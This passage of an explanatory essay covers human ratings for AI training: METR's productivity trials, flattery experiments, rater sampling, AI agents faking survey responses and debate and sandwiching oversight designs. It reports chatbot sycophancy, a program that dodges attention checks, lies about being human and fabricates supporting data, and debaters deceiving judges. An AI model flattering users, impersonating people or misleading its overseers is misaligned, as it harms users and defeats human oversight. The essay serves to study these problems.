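In the screen recordings that the researchers checked, these developers used AI on about five in six of the tasks where they had the option, even though it slowed them down. They could use it as little as they liked, so if they were trying to work quickly, their choices did not reliably reveal what served them. Becker and colleagues think that over-optimism probably contributed to the slowdown. Developers did each task only once, either with or without the option of using AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could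 tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the difference that AI made.

Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. They may have been willing to trade time for ease, which would make their choice reasonable but would not explain why they believed they had saved time.

The result applies to a few experts on large, familiar projects, using the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals range from a clear saving to a 9% slowdown.

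METR considers these figures unreliable because so many developers now refuse to work without AI. Some declined to join, although METR thinks that a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so the true time saving is likely to be larger. The refusals show how strongly developers prefer to have AI, but not how much time it saves them, because developers in the first trial were wrongly confident that it saved them time.

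### Why people like flattering answers

The developers were wrong about time, which is easy to measure. When people ask for advice about their own lives, they may prefer an answer simply because it takes their side. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people comparing chatbot answers were more likely to prefer those that matched the user's views. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much.

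*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on how flattering answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants read about a dispute from an online forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and were randomly assigned an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not.

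In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers about half a point higher for quality on a seven-point scale. Those who received them also felt more in the right, by 2.0 points in the imagined disputes and 1.0 in the real ones, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5 and 0.5 points. If a company trained a chatbot on these quality ratings, it would reward the answers that made people less willing to reconcile.

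It is harder to say whether this harmed the participants. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is some evidence that an apology was due. In the real ones, the chatbot was given only one side of the story, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions, not whether anyone apologised. Because they compared flattering AI answers with critical ones, the results don't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them more conciliatory.

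Flattery is a particular problem for ratings because it makes people more confident in their views before they score the answer. An answer that agrees with them then looks more accurate, so asking them to rate more carefully might not help much.

### From a choice to a reward

Even when people choose well, engineers need a model of how they choose before they can infer a reward. The Bradley–Terry formula links choices to a gap between two scores, but it doesn't specify how a rater arrives at a score for, say, a short clip of a robot. Engineers have usually assumed that raters add up the rewards earned during the clip, a sum known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, which is how far the clip falls short of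 the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

Their example compares two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts close to the wall and swerves away with only a scrape. Suppose a crash loses 100 points, a scrape loses 5, and nothing else affects the score. The first car has lost nothing yet, so its partial return of 0 is higher than the second car's −5. But the first car started out safe and can no longer avoid a crash, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100), or 100. The second car could not have avoided the scrape, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0), or 0.

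Most people would presumably prefer a swerve that scrapes a wall to driving towards it. An engineer who assumed that people chose the higher total reward would wrongly infer that scraping the wall earns more, when it actually earns less. When Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple simulated world, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Rewards inferred using regret also led to behaviour that fitted people's interests better.

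The regret model assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which they often can't outside their own field. The choice of model doesn't matter when two clips begin in the same situation, run to the end and involve no luck, because both models then predict the same choices. It matters little for two complete answers to a single factual question, which come close to this case. It matters more for replies in the middle of a conversation about a quarrel, because much of their value depends on what the user does next.

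### When is a rating enough?

Ratings work well when raters can observe the outcome that matters. If the aim is to write a funny joke, for example, the rater's amusement is the outcome. The students had a harder job because they had to predict their own learning, and the developers had to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In cases like these, researchers need to measure the outcome for at least a sample of answers before they rely on ratings for the rest.

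But measuring outcomes is expensive. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, the first METR trial would have cost about $74,000 in developers' pay, and its confidence interval was still 37 points wide. The same money would buy almost 150,000 ratings at the 50 cents per answer that Ghafouri and colleagues assumed. Outcomes can also take months to appear, and by then it may be impossible to tell which of a chatbot's answers caused them.

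A deeper objection is that the experimenter decides which outcome counts. METR measured speed, but a developer might reasonably care more about finishing the day less tired. Balepur and colleagues warn that bizarre or offensive memory aids may help people learn, so a system trained only on learning speed could produce more of them. They therefore used a statistical model to estimate each aid's "effectiveness", a single hidden quality inferred from students' ratings, direct choices and learning. Training on this combined measure produced memory aids that won 28% of comparisons against those produced by training on direct choices alone and lost 18%, with the rest tied. But GPT-4 judged these comparisons as a stand-in for students' direct choices, so the test could not show whether the new aids helped anyone learn.

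The objection is strongest where people disagree about values, and weaker where a preference rests on a factual belief. A developer who likes AI because it saves her time can be wrong about whether it does. It is harder to dispute the preference of a developer who likes AI because it makes work pleasant. Researchers could show both developers their measured times and ask again whether they want the tool. If only the first changes her mind, her original rating was a poor guide to what serves her, even though the second developer gave the same rating and it was a good guide for him.

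## Who should the raters be?

Even if raters pay attention, have settled preferences and know what is good for them, their combined verdict depends on who they are. If people in cities tend to prefer answer A and people in villages prefer B, a company that hires its raters in cities will train its chatbot to write A.

Survey researchers distinguish the target population, the sampling frame and the respondents. The target population is everyone whose views the researcher wants to know, such as all adults in Britain. The sampling frame is the list from which the researcher can recruit, such as everyone registered on a website that offers paid online tasks. The respondents are the people on that list who answer. A retired farmer may be missing from the frame because he never registered, and a busy nurse may register but never accept a task.

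Anyone testing an alignment method has to choose a target population. A company might care about its current users, or about everyone its chatbot's answers affect. With an oversight method such as debate, the developer can pick and train the judges, so the relevant population is the judges it would employ in practice.

### Reweighting a lopsided sample

Suppose that 80% of a company's raters are under 40 and the rest are older. Among the younger raters 60% prefer answer A to answer B, and among the older ones 30% do. A wins with

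0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

But if only 45% of the target population is under 40, support for A in that population is

0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.435

and A loses. The company can correct for this by weighting each answer by its group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A younger rater then counts as 0.45/0.8, or 0.56 of a person, and an older one as 0.55/0.2, or 2.75.

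Weighting reduces precision because the result depends heavily on a small group. With 1,000 raters, the 200 older ones supply more than half of the weighted total. By the usual approximation, the weighted sample is about as informative as a simple random sample of 566 people from the population, and the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 4.

A more serious limit is that weighting corrects only for traits the company has measured. Suppose half of the older population never does paid tasks online, and only 10% of those people prefer A. True support is then 20% among older people and 38% in the whole population. The weighted figure of 43.5% is still too high, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. Recording how comfortable each rater is with technology might help, but only if the uncomfortable raters resemble the people who never signed up.

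Weighting also works badly for very small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population but only 5 of 1,000 raters, each of the five counts four times. If one of them changes her mind, the estimate for the group moves by 20 points. The remedy is to recruit more people from the group at the start and then weight their answers down, as Pew Research Center did with Asian Americans in a survey in March 2026.

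### Where raters come from

Some raters are contracted labellers, whom a company trains and pays by the hour. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collected its Community Alignment dataset this way. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They went through training and attention tests, and people audited the raters' written explanations.

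When raters are hired this way, a few people can end up giving a great many answers. The table compares Community Alignment with PRISM (which Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistent scores) and with an earlier public dataset from Anthropic. All the figures except the averages and the last row come from Zhang, Milli and colleagues.

| | Anthropic's dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
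|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Average comparisons per rater | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 people, 2 countries | 2,215 people, 5 countries |
| Equivalent number of independent answers (see below) | 2,300 | 14,600 | 55,700 |

The last row shows why the number of raters matters. Suppose that a researcher wants to know how often people choose the longer of two answers, and that stable differences between raters account for 5% of the variation in their choices. If each rater makes m of the n comparisons, the data are worth as much as

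n / (1 + (m − 1) × 0.05)

answers from as many different people. Anthropic's dataset has six times as many comparisons as PRISM, but on this assumption it carries less than a sixth of the information about people in general. The same 115 raters could never provide the equivalent of more than 115/0.05, or 2,300 answers, however long they worked.

Crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) offer more people at short notice. Members sign themselves up and choose their tasks, so the sampling frame contains people who have spare time and want small payments. Membership is also uneven across the world. PRISM recruited through Prolific and found that workers outside Britain and America were mostly in Europe and North America, so it had to run 33 separate national studies with quotas to counter this.

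A probability panel recruits people at random instead of relying on volunteers. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes one such panel, made up of about 10,000 adults whom Pew selected at random from across the United States. Pew Research Center (2026) explains that recruiters post a letter and a small advance payment to a random sample of addresses. Those who join answer surveys regularly, mostly online, though some answer by telephone. Pew already knows a good deal about its panellists, so it does not have to collect the details needed for weighting in every survey. Its benchmarks on politics and religion come from another survey of random addresses, SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey*, which people could also answer on paper.

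Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 5,166 of the 5,602 panellists whom Pew approached completed a survey in August 2026, a response rate of 92%. The cumulative response rate, which also counts people who ignored the original recruitment or later dropped out, was 3%. Random selection means that nobody can join because they like the subject or want the money, but it doesn't guarantee that the respondents resemble the population. The 3% may be unusually patient or public-spirited in ways that Pew cannot correct by weighting. Pew puts the margin of error at 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a perfectly even sample of that size, so the survey is about as precise as an ideal sample of 3,750.

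Self-selected users are at the other extreme. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type in their own questions and vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Their real questions are valuable, but the visitors are mostly interested in technology, and many ask about programming. When the PRISM paper applied one ranking method to both datasets, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse among PRISM's participants than on Chatbot Arena, and a small open model called zephyr-7b did significantly better. The two groups also discussed different topics, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap was due to who the raters were.

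### How much do groups of raters differ?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to connect AI training with public opinion in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's panel to nine language models and compared the models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. Their similarity score depends on how far answers would have to move along the scale to make the two sets match. Suppose a question has four ordered options, the public splits evenly between the first two, and a model always picks the first. Half of the public's answers would have to move one step out of a possible three, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

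After training on human feedback, the groups that models resembled most shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's davinci, trained only on internet text, scored 0.77 for similarity to both very conservative and very liberal Americans. The later text-davinci-003, also trained on human feedback, scored 0.66 and 0.71, so the drop was about twice as large for conservatives. Both scores fell partly because the model gave one answer almost every time, such as approving of Joe Biden with a probability above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models, all now obsolete, and could not isolate the raters' influence because OpenAI's instructions and choice of training examples may have pushed the results the same way.

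*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) made it possible to study the raters directly. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. In each conversation, they wrote an opening message, scored replies from up to four models, and continued with the model whose reply they liked best. The researchers steered many conversations towards values and controversies, where they expected the most disagreement.

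The models' ranking depended on who was asked. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, and llama-7b fell seven places in Asia. Some of this is probably chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole dataset, the top ten models were so close that almost any of them could come first. Participants also raised different subjects, with older people asking more about elections and travel, for instance. Changing the raters therefore changes the questions in the training data as well as the ratings.

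Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew a small group, assigned the whole population the model that the group rated highest, and looked up how the population had rated it. Larger groups tended to choose models that the population rated higher. Groups of 100 American men tended to choose worse for the country than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the country as a whole than representative groups did, but worse for everyone who wasn't white, so average satisfaction can hide a loss to a minority. The most popular model in the American sample was participants' first choice only 45% of the time that they saw it, usually alongside three others, so no choice of raters would have produced one model that suited most people best.

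These differences can decide a vote even if raters' traits explain only about 2% of the variation in harm scores, as Li and colleagues found. Suppose that two groups are equally large, and that 57% of one and 43% of the other prefer answer A. Group membership then explains only 2% of the variation in people's choices, yet each group has a different favourite. A company may therefore be able to predict which answer will win from the mix of groups, even though it can infer little about one person's choice from that person's group.

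Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied the answers that raters choose from. The survey company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in all, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and picked one of four replies to each. The researchers had prepared two replies that leaned towards opposite values and a third that was balanced, while the fourth was an ordinary chatbot answer. Some sets contrasted religion and tradition with secular reasoning, and others personal freedom with economic and physical security. The researchers averaged each person's choices into a score from 0 to 1 for each contrast, leaving out requests where the person had picked the ordinary answer.

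People's scores spread widely around the middle in every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell on the side of secular reasoning and personal freedom, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that the models neglect most people's preferences.

The 41% is less informative than it looks because each person's score rests on few choices. If the requests were split evenly, each participant saw about seven for each contrast. Someone choosing at random among the three prepared replies would score above 0.7 or below 0.3 a quarter of the time. If the models' region began exactly at the midpoint of both scales, random choosers would land in it about 35% of the time. Some of the apparent variety in values may therefore be noise. The researchers could test this by splitting the requests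 in half, scoring each person on both halves and checking whether the scores agree.

Their second finding doesn't depend on these scores. When the researchers asked a typical model for four answers to the same request, only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned towards tradition. A devout rater comparing four secular replies to a message about grief can't express the preference that matters to her, and recruiting more devout raters would not help. A single instruction to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Models trained on comparisons between these more varied answers learned to favour whichever value the researchers had chosen. They won 70–90% of comparisons with the original model, while models trained on ordinary datasets won about 50%. Another language model acted as both rater and judge in that test, so it shows what a chatbot could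 learn from raters who always favoured the chosen value, and real raters would be less consistent.

The public Community Alignment dataset uses this way of generating answers. Its 3,603 raters are separate from the YouGov sample. For each of 2,582 requests, at least ten raters judged the same answers, so researchers can see how people disagree about them. PRISM's free-ranging conversations rarely allow this comparison.

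### When experts should do the rating

Representative raters make most sense for questions of value, such as how a chatbot should talk about faith to someone in mourning, because it is hard to name an expert whose preferences should override those of the people concerned. Their initial answers can still mislead, because people sometimes change their minds after discussing a question. Some projects therefore ask citizens to deliberate first.

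A representative sample protects against raters with unusual tastes, but it doesn't help when most people would get a factual question wrong, such as whether two medicines are safe together. Suppose that only 30% of adults would pick the correct answer, because the wrong one sounds more reassuring. Ratings from even a flawless probability sample of 10,000 people would train the reward model to score the wrong answer higher. One pharmacist who is right 90% of the time would be a better source than all of them.

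Experts can also notice mistakes in their own field that lay raters can't, such as a missing warning or an invented citation. As AI answers get better, the remaining mistakes are likely to be of this kind, which strengthens the argument for experts even though they cost more and are harder to find.

But expertise is narrow. The developers in METR's study knew their software well and could tell long tasks from short ones, yet they were wrong about whether AI was saving them time. A pharmacist is a poor judge of whether a frightened patient will understand an explanation, while a lay rater can report directly whether they understood it. Experts' ratings also reflect their values. If doctors rate answers about whether to continue a painful treatment, the reward model will learn their views on how much suffering a few extra months of life are worth, along with their medical knowledge.

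One option is to have different raters judge different parts of an answer. If a chatbot advises families on whether an elderly parent should stop driving, doctors and road-safety researchers could judge whether it states the risk of an accident correctly, while a representative sample of the public could judge how it should weigh that risk against the parent's independence. In practice, though, raters usually compare whole answers with a single click, so researchers cannot tell which part they were judging.

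Experiments on scalable oversight also rely on experts. In a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts work with an AI system that knows more than they do, and researchers test whether the pair can match the verdicts of experts. Those verdicts stand in for the ground truth, so the experts' mistakes limit how accurate the test can be.

### Careless, fraudulent and AI-written answers

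All of this assumes that the raters are who they say they are and that they read the answers. To detect inattentive raters, researchers use attention checks, such as an instruction to tick "disagree" on one line of a form. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, a study of attitudes to AI in the courts, excluded 616 of 2,000 participants for failing at least one of two checks. It also cites failure rates from 5–9% for easy checks to about 60% for demanding ones. The number of participants classed as careless therefore depends heavily on how hard the check is, and strict checks may exclude slow readers as well as careless ones. Filters for inconsistent answers may also discard sincere views.

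Other participants lie about who they are. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker identities. Many respondents who looked like bots were people in other countries who spoke little English. Surveys with a public link are even more vulnerable to fraud. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care questionnaire that received 32 responses in three weeks. In the fourth week, the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them.

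Language models have made cheating easier. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of MTurk workers had used one to complete a summarising task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and recorded what they typed and pasted. They suspected AI help from fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and from more than 80% on MTurk. They had no ground truth, and they counted people who used a chatbot only to tidy up their grammar the same as people who let it write everything. They found no sign of AI use in a group of 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked not to use it. When they blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, the answers got worse.

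A program can also take the whole survey without a person's help. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents one that adopts a persona, remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. Westwood also reports that it could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data to support it. Respondents like that could make a useless alignment method appear to work.

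The fact that an AI system can pass as a participant does not show how many do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use AI for help, programs that can complete a survey when given the link, and programs that can keep a platform account for months undetected. They argue that Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey. The distinction is sound, although one of the five authors works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood rejected their letter.

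A study funded by Prolific checked real survey responses for AI use. Its detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The detector had correctly sorted 249 test cases. But Prolific has not released it to outside researchers, so Westwood objects that nobody can verify the result.

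In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published an independent test for AI agents answering surveys. They first tried it on 211 people whom they watched in person. From twelve checks, they kept five that real people almost never failed and AI systems often failed. The best one flagged unnatural typing. Another hid instructions in transparent text that a program would read and a person would not see. A third asked for knowledge that few people have, so a correct answer was suspicious. Of the people they watched, 2.4% failed at least one of the five checks. Online, the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 9–20% on five other platforms and 41% on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026.

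These rates include people who pasted in text or looked up an answer, so they probably overstate the number of autonomous programs. Prolific's 6% is 12 people out of 200, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate in the room. The checks would miss some subtler uses of AI, and they did miss a program whose designer knew all of them in advance. That program was slow and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so nobody would have run it for profit. But its cost is about $46 for each hour the survey would take a person, which is less than some of Community Alignment's raters earned.

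Preference data is harder to check because a rater who only clicks on A or B leaves no typing to inspect. Asking for a written reason for some comparisons, as Community Alignment did for 44% of them, gives the researcher something to examine. Software that analyses only the finished text is not enough. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026), existing detectors caught careless use of AI but did little better than chance against programs that imitated a whole respondent. Adding clues from behaviour across the survey improved the results.

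Even a small share of AI raters could matter, because their errors would not cancel out. Suppose 45% of people prefer A, and language models always choose it because it resembles their own writing. If models supply 10% of the answers, A's share becomes 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1, or 50.5%, and A wins. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues saw a similar shift when they asked whether it is ethical to use AI to complete surveys. Average approval was 2.33 points among MTurk participants and 0.86 among those who took part in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a check, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance.

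### Can language models replace the participants?

Some researchers openly use AI in place of participants, mostly to save money and time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate this way, with a strong model arguing and weaker models standing in for the human judge. The experiment used 128 questions with known answers from each of nine sets, and required about five million pieces of generated text. At ten minutes per question, a person would need 192 hours to judge every question once, and the researchers compared several forms of oversight using several judges.

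Researchers compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign, and the assigned answer is right half the time. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every set of questions. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could quote from an article that the judges had not read, though judges who had the article did better still. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate helped a little or not at all compared with the judge answering alone.

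Kenton and colleagues also ran open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it chooses. The judges were just as likely to believe it when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. In open debate, where the adviser also chose its answer but an opponent argued for the other one, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice but slightly worse at accepting a correct one.

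It is uncertain whether these results apply to people. The judges were less able than the debaters, as people may one day be less able than the AI systems they supervise, but a weak language model does not make the same mistakes as a person. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly rather than to weigh arguments, which would make debate look worse than it is. They call for comparisons with human judges. Carro and colleagues made one in 2026 and found that the human and model judges diverged.

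Other researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, a method known as silicon sampling. They describe an invented person to the model, with an age, a job and a home town, and ask it to answer as that person would. In an early American study, Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to reproduce patterns of political opinion fairly well. But Santurkar and colleagues found that asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's.

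Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, tested newer models against a national survey of over 8,000 Koreans. They had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model EXAONE each answer as about 8,000 invented people, saying whether they used services such as online video or generative AI. The simulated percentages were wrong by 14 to 19 points on average. They roughly matched the survey on which services were more popular, but Gemini exaggerated the differences between age groups, and EXAONE's answers were consistent with a general tendency to say yes. Exaggerating group differences would be particularly misleading in preference data, because groups would look more divided than they are and disagreement within each group would disappear.

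Kim and Cho then corrected the simulations using 30% of the real responses. The average error for groups defined by age and sex fell from 18.3 to 4.9 points for Gemini, and from 15.1 to 4.4 for EXAONE. But using that 30% of real responses alone gave an error of 3.6 points. The corrected simulations were better only when the researchers had fewer than roughly 250 to 860 real responses, and then by at most 2.3 points. The survey asked about habits in one country, and simulations might do better or worse on preferences between chatbot answers.

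Researchers can still use simulated participants to rehearse a study. Simulations can help them find broken links, unclear instructions and questions that give away their answers, or choose which of twenty versions of a debate to try on people first. Using simulations to reject a version is riskier, since people might succeed where the models fail. Simulations alone cannot establish how accurate human judges are, how much a method helps them, or what a population prefers, because each of those claims must be checked against data from people. PRISM's participants earned about £10.50 each for 70 minutes' work, so 500 people at that rate would cost £5,250 before fees.

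## How is an oversight experiment designed?

Once a team has found suitable judges, it needs questions with known answers to test them on. The method itself is meant for questions without known answers, since, as Irving and Askell point out, developers who had the right answers could train the AI system on them directly. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions that the experimenter can answer and the judge can't. The judge uses the method without seeing the correct answer, and the experimenter then checks the judge's verdict against it.

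### Sandwiching

The sandwiching design works the same way, with experts' verdicts as the answer key. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gave it this name because the AI system is more capable at the task than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. Engineers first train the system using demonstrations and feedback from the experts. Then the non-experts try to bring it to the same standard with the method under test. For example, people who can't program might oversee a system that writes code, or people who speak only English might oversee one that translates into French, with just a dictionary to help them. The experts must not contribute anything to this second attempt, including old training data, because the design imitates a future with no experts to ask.

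*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle in which the non-experts keep working until they are convinced that the system performs well, and the experts mark it only after that. Researchers can use the marks to improve the method and run the cycle again, but the aim is a method that works at the first attempt. The non-experts therefore also have to judge correctly when to stop.

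Their own experiment simplified the design. Participants could chat with the AI system but not retrain it, and an existing answer key for multiple-choice questions replaced the experts. This is much cheaper, but it only tests whether a person can reach the right answer with the system's help, not whether a system trained on that person's verdicts would improve.

Cotra thinks that a method which works in several fields, and for non-experts at several levels of ability, has a good chance of still working when an AI system becomes slightly better than the best experts. That seems reasonable for a small step, but the argument is weaker for a system that is far ahead of everyone or is trying to mislead its judges. One commenter on Cotra's post doubted even the easier cases. The commenter would expect a business owner who knows no law and has a lawyer draft a contract to end up with a worse one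 than an owner with legal expertise would produce, even though people have had centuries to solve that problem.

### A debate about one pixel

Irving and Askell built a website to try out debate with three people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. One debater names the right animal and the other has to lie. They can talk to the judge and draw rectangles on the photograph, and the judge sees the rectangles without the image beneath them. At the end, each debater may reveal a single pixel, which is the only evidence that can't be false.

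In their example, the honest debater says that the animal is a dog and marks a long, floppy ear. The liar claims that part of it is a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that the head would then be in a spot where there is only brick, and the liar answers that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater says that there would then be an edge inside a certain rectangle, but the rectangle is all one colour. The liar gives up. Each reply had committed the liar to a claim about a smaller area, until a single pixel could show that the claim was false.

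The honest side won most of their informal games, but Irving and Askell don't trust the result. A judge could ask both debaters to name as many details of the photograph as possible in 15 seconds. The honest one would only have to look, while a human liar would struggle to invent a consistent picture that quickly. The trick would probably not expose a language model, which can write false details as quickly as true ones. Irving and Askell call such clues "tells", and avoiding them is one of their nine criteria for a good task.

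| Criterion | Problem if the task lacks it | Does the pixel debate meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter knows the true answer | Nobody can mark the verdict | Yes |
| The false answer is plausible | Honesty wins however poor the judge is | Yes, the judge sees almost nothing |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Asking the judge directly would be enough | Yes |
| A full proof is too long for the debate | One side can prove its case without a debate | Yes, it would be a huge list of pixels |
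| The judge can check some facts | The judge can only guess, as with a coin flip that only the debaters saw | Yes, two pixels |
| There are no tells | Honesty wins for reasons that don't apply to AI | No |
| Questions, judges and debaters are plentiful | The study is too small | Yes for questions, since any pet photograph will do |
| The task involves a known bias (optional) | The study can't show whether debate corrects the bias | No |
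| The task is realistic (ideally) | The result may not carry over to science or ethics | No |

Some of these criteria conflict. A question must be easy enough for the experimenter to know the answer and hard enough for a false answer to be plausible. Each further restriction leaves fewer questions and people to choose from. When a task involves a known bias, the correct answer can be too easy to prove. For example, psychologists have long studied biases by asking people to choose between options such as a certain $2 and a gamble with a 40% chance of $1 and a 60% chance of $3. If the question is which option pays more on average, an honest debater can settle it in one line by calculating that the gamble averages $2.20.

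Realism is the hardest quality to achieve while keeping the others. Irving and Askell also tried debates about theoretical computer science, with experts as debaters and laypeople as judges. They planned to show judges a finished transcript to hide tells such as hesitation, and the debaters had little contact with a layperson while producing it. The layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, one judge asked questions throughout, and other people judged the transcript afterwards.

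### Hiding information or choosing less skilled judges

An experimenter can put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding information. In a common version, the debaters can read a story of about 5,000 words, while the judge sees only a question about it and whatever the debaters quote. This design is convenient because almost anyone can be a judge, anyone with half an hour can check the answer, and the experimenter controls how much to hide. If the judges do well, debaters can evidently lead people to the decisive passage, and people can recognise it. But these judges would have understood the story if they had read it, so their success is little evidence of how well judges would assess arguments they can't follow even with all the facts.

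Researchers can instead choose judges who lack a skill. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked non-specialists about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could read the whole question and still not know which answer was right. Success in this design is better evidence that an oversight method would work in its intended use, where an AI system knows more about a field than its judge. The design takes more work because experts have to write or check the questions, and researchers must confirm that the judges lack the relevant knowledge. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, participants were right 55% of the time before they received any help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

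Sandwiching needs judges who are worse than the AI system at the task, but Bowman and colleagues found that some of their participants were not. They hired five people for each of two tasks, and in each group one person did far better unaided than the other four, scoring 84% against 57% on exam questions and 89% against 49% on a reading test. The researchers left both people out of the results, but they acknowledge that removing strong performers made it harder to see cases in which the AI system was no help.

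Their reading test used a third method, a time limit. Participants had five minutes for stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Such participants lack only time, so a good result shows that the oversight method can save effort for people who could have done the task anyway.

### Choosing the comparison

Even with good questions and suitable judges, a success rate means little without a comparison. Researchers use at least five comparison conditions, each to answer a different question.

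| Condition | What the judge has to go on | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | The question alone | Is the method better than no help? |
| Consultancy | One adviser with an assigned answer, right half the time | Does an opponent protect the judge from an adviser who is often wrong? |
| Open consultancy | One adviser arguing for the answer it chose | Is the method better than simply consulting a capable AI system? |
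| Arguments for both sides | A separate argument for each answer, with no rebuttals | Does the exchange between debaters add anything? |
| Plain deference | Nothing, since the AI system's own answer stands | Does the person add anything? |

An unaided judge can be too easy to beat. If debaters quote from a hidden story, the judge in a debate has seen more of the story than the unaided judge, and that alone could explain a better score. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this the weak baseline problem. They think consultancy is also a weak baseline, because a judge in a debate always hears the case for the right answer, while half the time a judge in a consultancy hears only the case for the wrong one.

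The choice between consultancy and open consultancy matters most when judges tend to defer. If an adviser argues for the right answer in a share q of cases, then with two possible answers

accuracy = q × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − q) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

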